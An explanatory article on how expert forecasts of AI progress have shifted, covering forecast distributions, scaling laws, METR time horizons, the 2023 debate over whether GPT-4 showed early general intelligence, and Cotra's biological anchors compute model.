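# How expert forecasts of AI progress have changed over time

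## What an AI timeline states and why its date can move

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, usually one at which machines match or surpass people at intellectual work. AI companies, survey panels, forecasting groups and individual researchers have published many such forecasts since 2020, and most of these forecasters have since changed their dates. The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed, according to an observation by Helen Toner that the philosopher Toby Ord cites in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years, and people with long ones saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty. Many people who expect it in ten or twenty years are now said to have long timelines.

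### A spread of years

Careful forecasters do not name one year. They spread their probability over many years, as in this invented forecast from the end of 2026:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

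The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving, here 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AI can arrive no earlier than the present but could take decades longer than expected. This forecaster gives only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

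Real forecasts have much the same shape. Ord describes the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median was 2030, four years away. Ord objects that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, when Kokotajlo's forecast ran from 2027 at the 10% point to some time after 2050 at the 90% point.

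Group forecasts are more complicated because the members disagree with one another and each is also unsure. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the combined distribution, such as the 20% and 80% points, instead of a single median year. It also suggests showing how much the experts disagree. In its example, the middle half of the surveyed experts gave probabilities of automation by 2103 that ranged from 25% to 100%.

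### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. None of these definitions has a test that everyone accepts, so each forecast uses its own.

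A forecast date can move by decades depending on which milestone it refers to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 20% chance by 2079.

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. Ord's median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That is eight years later than Kokotajlo's 2030, but an unknown part of the gap comes from a difference in definition. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point at which AI takes over AI research and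 the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder (a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI).

Even after AGI arrives, people may disagree about the date. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems already count as AGI. Ord would set a slightly higher standard but accepts that whether they qualify as AGI is now debatable.

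### Compute and scaling laws

Several of the best-known forecasts start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Raw compute understates progress, because researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less calculation. This is algorithmic progress, and effective compute combines the two:

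effective compute = physical compute × gain from better methods

If a company uses four times as much compute as it did a year earlier, and its new methods need only a third of the compute to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The gain from new methods depends on which result is used for the comparison, because a method may reduce the compute needed to predict text by much more or much less than it reduces the compute needed to write working software.

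A scaling law relates compute to error. For a language model, the error (or "loss") is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, averaged over a large body of text. With the training method held fixed, the law has roughly this form:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the positive constants a and b from training runs of different sizes. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains of that part by another 11%. The curve appeals to forecasters mainly because it is regular enough to extend easily into the future.

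Inferring a model's abilities from its error is difficult. L is an average over every token, most of them easy, so small gains everywhere can lower it by the same amount as getting a few hard steps right. The formula has no term for writing a program or proving a theorem. A forecaster has to supply the link between error and abilities separately, and until now people have mostly learned it after the fact.

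OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, compares the company's models by their error on one fixed test set. GPT-3.5, with an error of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Abilities can also improve while this error hardly changes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the measure, though they are almost three years apart. The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages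 of training.

The error has since begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after February. Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

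### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures abilities more directly, using an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one-second questions to projects of many hours, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them, so that each task had a human time t. Then they ran each AI about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

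p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, t must be smaller than h by a factor of e^(1.39/β), which is about five if β is 0.86 and the logarithms are natural. The measured 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

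METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from contractors new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A 50% horizon also does not mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

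Equal proportional gains in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty, which matters for anyone extending the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AIs barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

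Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### Why a published date moves

One reason a forecast's date can move is new evidence. In late 2026 METR estimated that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks updates like this one were months overdue, since the AI companies had already been saying that their own progress was speeding up. If so, forecasters can revise their dates months after the evidence appears.

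Forecasters also correct their models or the data that go into them. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its horizon measurements, so a forecast built on those numbers could shift with no change in any AI system. Definitions also change. Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast was for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, which is not quite the event the 2030 median refers to.

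A group's median forecast can change when its membership does. If three people answer 2030, 2035 and 2060, their median is 2035. If two newcomers then answer 2029 and 2030, the median drops to 2030 although nobody has changed their mind. This is a concern for online forecasting communities, whose members seem to be unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours notes.

The last reason a forecast date can move is that time passes. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already, the chance of still having no AGI after n years is 0.9^n. This reaches one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6, so at the start of 2023 the forecaster's median is about 2029.6. If three years go by without AGI and the forecaster's 10% estimate stays the same, the median at the start of 2026 is about 2032.6. A newspaper could then correctly report that the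 forecaster has pushed AGI back by three years, even though the estimate behind the date has not changed.

Similarly, if the forecast AI does not arrive in 2027 or 2028, the forecaster removes those years from the table above and scales up the remaining 70% to total 100%. The median then moves from 2030 to 2032.

So a median date can predictably move later as long as AGI fails to arrive. But a consistent forecaster cannot expect to revise the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2029, in a known direction. Suppose that probability is 30% and a test result is due. A good result, which has a 25% chance, would raise it to 60%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. The average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as the current forecast. If the average were 40%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 40% today.

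The constant-chance forecaster follows this rule. At the start of 2023, the forecaster gives AGI a 52.2% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. A year later, that probability will have fallen to 46.9% if AGI has not arrived, which is 90% likely, or risen to 100% if it has. The weighted average is still 52.2%, because the unlikely large rise offsets the likely small fall.

A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore some evidence that a forecaster reacts too slowly. If revisions up and down were equally likely, five in a row in the same direction would happen by chance one time in sixteen. But they need not be equally likely, as the last example shows, and forecasters do not learn independently. If fifty people all shorten their timelines after ChatGPT, they are reacting to something closer to one surprise than fifty. A large revision can also be reasonable when the news was improbable.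 Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one in 2026, so a consistent forecaster in that position would have had to change their forecast a lot.

A series of revisions in the same direction does not show whether the latest date is too early or too late. A forecaster who has shortened their timeline five times may now have a date that fits the evidence, or one that is too early. Forecasters have also moved in different directions. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's dates moved later, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for his long timelines, moved earlier.

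## The 2023 claims that language models showed early general intelligence

In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that month, "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

Calling GPT-4 an early AGI is a claim about the present, so unlike a forecast for 2030, it can be wrong immediately, and no later model can make it true. People can also make one kind of claim without the other. Sébastien Bubeck, the first author, who then led the machine learning foundations group at Microsoft Research, was much surer about the present than about the future. In *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* (2023), a Microsoft Research interview from the same month, he said it was not clear whether the acceleration would continue. He also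 described a failed private forecast from his time as a doctoral student ten or fifteen years earlier, when he had guessed that a machine would beat people at Go by about 2020 and that language would take perhaps another twenty years. By his account, GPT-3 had more or less dealt with language by 2020.

Many other people did bring their forecasts forward in 2023. Researchers in a large survey gave much earlier dates than a year before, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly moved theirs closer too.

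### What the Microsoft researchers tested

The group worked with an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, partly for safety, so the public never used the exact version described in the paper.

Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They added that GPT-4 did not come close to doing everything a person can do, and that they were not claiming it had goals of its own. Their "AGI" is therefore much weaker than the AGI whose arrival most forecasters try to predict.

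They also avoided relying on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers usually use to compare models. Bubeck gave Microsoft Research two reasons. First, GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training. It knew a hidden code that Google had put in its BIG-bench suite to help developers keep the suite out of their training data. Second, the benchmarks were too easy and revealed little about how well a model invents things, uses tools or holds a conversation. So the group made up questions, asked follow-ups and judged the answers. They conceded in the paper that this approach was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards.

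In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, because he could not imagine that anyone had put a TikZ unicorn online. The drawing was crude but had a head, legs, a tail and a horn. The group then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did, in the right place. Simple copying would not explain that, since the model had to work out which shapes made up the head.

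To test coding, the group gave GPT-4 100 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. All of the problems were posted after October 2022, by which time OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4. GPT-4 solved 38% of them in one attempt, about the same as the average human user, and 53% in five. It also passed the site's mock interviews for Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user on Amazon's. Bubeck thought a headline saying that Amazon could now hire GPT-4 would be misleading, because interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not.

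In one of the mathematics questions, a rabbit population multiplies by a every year, and then children adopt b of the rabbits. The population starts at x and is 27x − 26 after three years, and the task was to find a and b. After three years there are a³x − (a² + a + 1)b rabbits, so a³ is 27 and a is 3, which means 13b is 26 and b is 2. GPT-4 solved this, but it scored only 42.5% on a benchmark of competition problems for school students. Bubeck described a model that could solve olympiad-level problems and still make primary-school mistakes when adding two numbers.

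The group also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They adapted a classic test in which a child says where a doll will look for a marble that someone moved while the doll was away. In their version, Alice saves a file in a shared online folder, Bob moves it without telling her, and the question is where Alice will look. GPT-4 answered correctly. Bubeck said in the interview that he could not distinguish GPT-4 from an adult on this skill. He also said it had given him good advice about an argument with his wife, though that anecdote is weak evidence of the skill.

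The paper also describes GPT-4's failures. For example, the model failed when asked to change one number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106. A person can solve this by trying each number in turn. Changing the 4 to a 6 works, and changing any other number would need a fraction. Bubeck argued that a model that produces one word after another cannot plan ahead in this way. Once it has written a wrong step, that step becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it continues with text that justifies the mistake.

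GPT-4 made arithmetic errors for a related reason. When it gave the value of an expression like the one above without showing any working, it was right only 58% of the time, even with single-digit numbers. When it wrote out the steps, it was right every time for numbers up to 40 and 90% of the time for numbers up to 200. Bubeck and colleagues attributed this to a small working memory, since the model could do each step but lost track of intermediate results it had not written down.

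GPT-4 also invented facts. When asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it gave the wrong gate. It retained nothing from one conversation to the next and could not easily learn a new concept. These last two gaps mattered most to Bubeck, who told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 was AGI in lower-case letters and would be AGI in capital letters if it had memory and learning.

### The essay that said AGI had arrived

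Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a stronger claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023. They argued that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a former director of research there, had moved to Stanford.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their case on generality. Earlier AI systems did one job, or a fixed set of jobs chosen by engineers. Deep Blue played chess, for example, and MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections. The new models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They could also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasized this ability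 most, because it extends a model's range from what was in the training data to whatever a user can describe. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" acknowledged that language models invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes and could pass law and medical exams without being fit to practise. It argued that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would take superintelligence. I think this is the weak point of the argument, because an ordinary adult with a pencil can add correctly and does not make up legal precedents.

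Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay gives four explanations for why others are reluctant to agree that language models show general intelligence: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about tests bear on whether the claim is true. The essay more usefully separates two kinds of criticism. Some critics say that a system does not count unless it was built in a certain way, for example with explicit symbols and logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because they think a good enough test should settle the matter. Other critics predict that systems built in the current way will fail such tests, and this prediction would be wrong if a system passed.

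Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the essay names as an opponent, replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He described the claim as one of many premature ones, going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer. The hosts of a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), accused the essay of moving the goalposts, the same accusation that people who think AGI has arrived make against the sceptics.

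In November 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, cites both the Microsoft paper and the essay as rival views of the same models. It rates a system on how well it performs and on whether it does so in one narrow field or across a wide range of tasks:

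| Level | Performance compared with people | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
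| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | None |

Narrow systems ranked much higher, with the grammar checker Grammarly and the image generator DALL-E 2 classed as expert narrow AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) later added a class in between for systems that are expert in some field but only emerging elsewhere, and gave medical versions of general models as examples.

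Google DeepMind's level 1 rating, "Emerging AGI", means nearly the same as Microsoft's phrase "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers gave that rating to several chatbots, including Llama 2, which anyone could download. On this scale Microsoft's claim looks fairly modest, and the dispute over the essay was largely about whether level 1 should be called AGI.

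### The objections and the replies

Within days of the Microsoft paper's release, Marcus wrote that outsiders could not test its claim properly while OpenAI kept the training data secret. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before the paper came out, so anyone with a subscription could try the same questions, but on a different version of the model. Bubeck said in a talk at MIT that spring that the model's unicorn drawings got worse once OpenAI trained it for safety. Outsiders could check roughly what GPT-4 could do, but they could not reproduce the paper's results.

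Critics also suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers during training. Bubeck distrusted benchmarks for this reason, so his group tested the model by asking it to draw a unicorn and solve recent LeetCode problems. The engineer Horace He tested it on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, and new LeetCode problems may resemble old ones more than new contest problems do. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, but they suggest that part of GPT-4's coding ability was recall.

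The choice of examples is harder to defend, because a list of successes shows that a model can do something but not how often it succeeds. A reader sees one conversation about a unicorn or a rabbit and cannot tell how many similar conversations went badly. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was informal and presented the work as a first step. They also ran some ordinary tests scored as percentages, and GPT-4 did noticeably less well on those than in the chosen examples.

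Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the paper's claims. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its search engine. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that the paper was an example of big companies using the research paper format for publicity. Microsoft's interest is a reason to discount the enthusiastic language, but a weaker reason to discount the GPT-4 failures that the paper describes in detail, since there was no commercial motive to publish them.

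The most damaging evidence against these claims came from people who changed the puzzles slightly. The psychologist Tomer Ullman altered theory-of-mind questions that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, had answered well. In one, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in GPT-4, the better model that the Microsoft paper had studied. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

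With access to the model and its training data, outsiders could have settled much of this in 2023 by running each probe on a hundred variants and searching the data for near copies. Those tests would not have settled whether to call GPT-4 AGI. Marcus and Bubeck agreed that it was unreliable at arithmetic, forgot every conversation and made things up, but they disagreed about what those facts implied.

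The evidence of 2023 also could not show how long the failures would last, which forecasters of AGI needed to know. If next-word prediction itself caused them, more computing power would not remove them, and AGI was probably further off than GPT-4 made it look. If they came from the way people were using the models, they might go away quickly. Bubeck thought next-word prediction might be a fine way to train a model but too limiting for producing answers. He said that hallucination, the invention of facts, might be a fatal flaw or might be fixable with patches, and that nobody knew which.

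### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 against a definition

Two years later a large group that included both Marcus and Bengio tried to measure how far AI was from AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones. They adapted the human tests to AI and gave ten broad abilities 10% of the score each, so that a perfect score means AGI.

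| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

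The scores differ from the Microsoft group's assessment of GPT-4 in theory of mind and arithmetic. GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind and planning, which both count as on-the-spot reasoning, although Bubeck had said he could not distinguish its theory of mind from an adult's. It got full marks in arithmetic, which the Microsoft group had listed as a failure. Part of the explanation must be that the tests differ, and the marks are also coarse, with only two points each for theory of mind and arithmetic.

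Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed exam, and anyone can judge whether a model does them, so two graders could reach different totals. They recommend reporting the score for each ability as well as the total, because an AI could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory. They weight the abilities equally but call this one choice among many.

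How much the weights matter is easy to see. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness in one ability should count for more than an average allows, as it does in people, and varies an exponent p that controls this. The usual formula for such an average is:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the score on one ability as a fraction of the maximum. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4. When p is 0.5, GPT-5's score falls to 49% and GPT-4's to 15%. As p approaches zero, both scores approach zero, because each model scored zero on at least one ability. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on the choice of p.

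*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a deeper problem with borrowing human tests. Psychologists have standardised these tests so that different examiners can run them in the same way, but that does not establish that an item measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Bubeck's point about job interviews applies here too, since an interviewer of humans need not check that the candidate will remember anything next week. Google DeepMind returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposing its own list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and still complaining of a lack of empirical grounding.

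In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues also forecast that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year because of the remaining barriers, especially hallucination and models' inability to keep learning.

### What has become of the failures

Epoch AI's index rates models from different years on one capability scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scores barely higher, but Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The sceptics of 2023 could therefore feel vindicated for about a year, before later models overcame most of the listed failures.

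Models overcame their weaknesses in arithmetic and planning first, largely for the reason the Microsoft experiments had hinted at. GPT-4 added far more accurately when it wrote out its steps. From late 2024, OpenAI and then other companies trained models to write out long working before answering, which lets them try ideas and abandon them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and planning in the 2025 scoring. METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete now exceed 16 hours of human working time, and tasks of that length require planning.

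Working memory for text has also stopped being a serious limit. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for it, and GPT-5 could read much longer documents. GPT-5 lost working-memory marks only for sounds, images and video.

In 2023 Bubeck said that a model would unambiguously cross a limit if it proved theorems that people could not. He wondered what it would mean if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers, in a form that a computer could check but no human could understand. GPT-5 did not prove it, but a proof found with AI followed in November 2026. Bubeck had moved to OpenAI by then, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. The nearest thing to a sequel to his 2023 paper is *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which he and others published in November 2025. Like the earlier paper, it is a collection of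 case studies, but these are of working scientists using the model, and they include a few modest new mathematical results.

Long-term memory has changed the least. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new information, so by the standard Bubeck set in 2023, GPT-5 still did not qualify as AGI. Companies work around this by saving notes from earlier conversations and feeding them back to the model, or by giving it a very large amount of text to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they mislead people about how close AGI is, since they are expensive and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had similarly listed continual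 learning, structured memory of past events and long-term planning as weaknesses. Long-term planning is now a poor example.

Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 scored any points for avoiding hallucination. Some leading models of late 2026 still often guess when they do not know the answer, while others rarely do. GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why two leading models of spring 2026 failed at unfamiliar games that require this skill. The developers have since replaced both models.

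### The argument in 2026

The claim that AGI already exists returned in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made it in *Nature*, with better models to support it. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they describe three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what a Turing test requires, and people in one such test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had met the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third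 because hardly any human meets it.

Much of their argument is about what general intelligence does not require. They say it does not require perfection, because no person is perfect. They also say it does not require a body, and cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor do they think hallucination rules it out, since people have false memories. Chen thinks opponents often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

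This case is stronger than the 2023 essay's, mainly because the models are stronger. But the comparison with individual humans also counts against it. Few people win olympiad medals, but nearly everyone can learn a colleague's name on Monday and still know it on Friday. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand "instant learning" beyond anything we ask of a person. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that models lacked slow, ordinary learning, which we do expect of people.

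Chen and colleagues judge people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Another objection is that good outputs are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, because we formed the concept by observing humans, whereas engineers built language models on a known principle, the prediction of the next token. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call this objection prescriptive, because no test result could answer it. Bergen's observation that researchers do not understand why the systems they built are so capable also weakens the objection somewhat.

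In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that they answered online between 1 and 9 October, and that the poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. By that definition, 23 respondents (22.3%) said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

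The 103 respondents were probably not a random sample, and Playtech warns against treating the result as a scientific consensus. Almost 44% came from Europe and only 21% from North America, where many of the leading AI companies are. Even if the sample were random, the true share who think AGI exists could range from about 15% to 31%.

In the same poll, 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods were enough, and 26.2% that they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the share who thought superintelligence would take a breakthrough at 69.6%. Oddly, more people said that AI already speeds up its own development with little human help (26.2%) than said that AGI already exists, so at least a few of them believe that AI can now improve itself without being generally intelligent.

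## The biological anchors forecast and its compute model

About a fifth of the Cybernews respondents thought current methods were enough to reach AGI. One way to forecast when that would happen is to estimate how much compute those methods would need and when a company could afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her median date was about 2050. Most of her assumptions held up well over the next six years, but few forecasters would now give a date that late.

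Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. She used "transformative" to mean raising economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% to 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary of the report, explains that the question is appealing because it treats compute, which is measurable, as a key bottleneck.

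### Estimating the compute from biology

Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it and the processes that produced it as guides. She worked out six "anchors", all assuming 2020 algorithms. Later summaries often count four or five, because three of the six differ in only one setting.

The three neural network anchors assume a model somewhat bigger than a human brain that learns in roughly the way existing neural networks do. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, a very uncertain figure, and allowed the model ten times as much because human designs are probably less efficient than evolved ones. She measured the model's time in "subjective seconds". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, which is three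 or four words of text. Based on existing networks, she estimated that a model using 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

The next step was to estimate how much experience the model would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of separate learning experiences the model needs. Earlier research on language models suggested that this number grows a little more slowly than the model's size, with α around 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is the length of each experience in subjective seconds, or roughly how long a model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

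Cotra's example was a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She set the horizon at an hour, since people need hours to get good at a game, and guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. With 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a K of 1,700, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained one.

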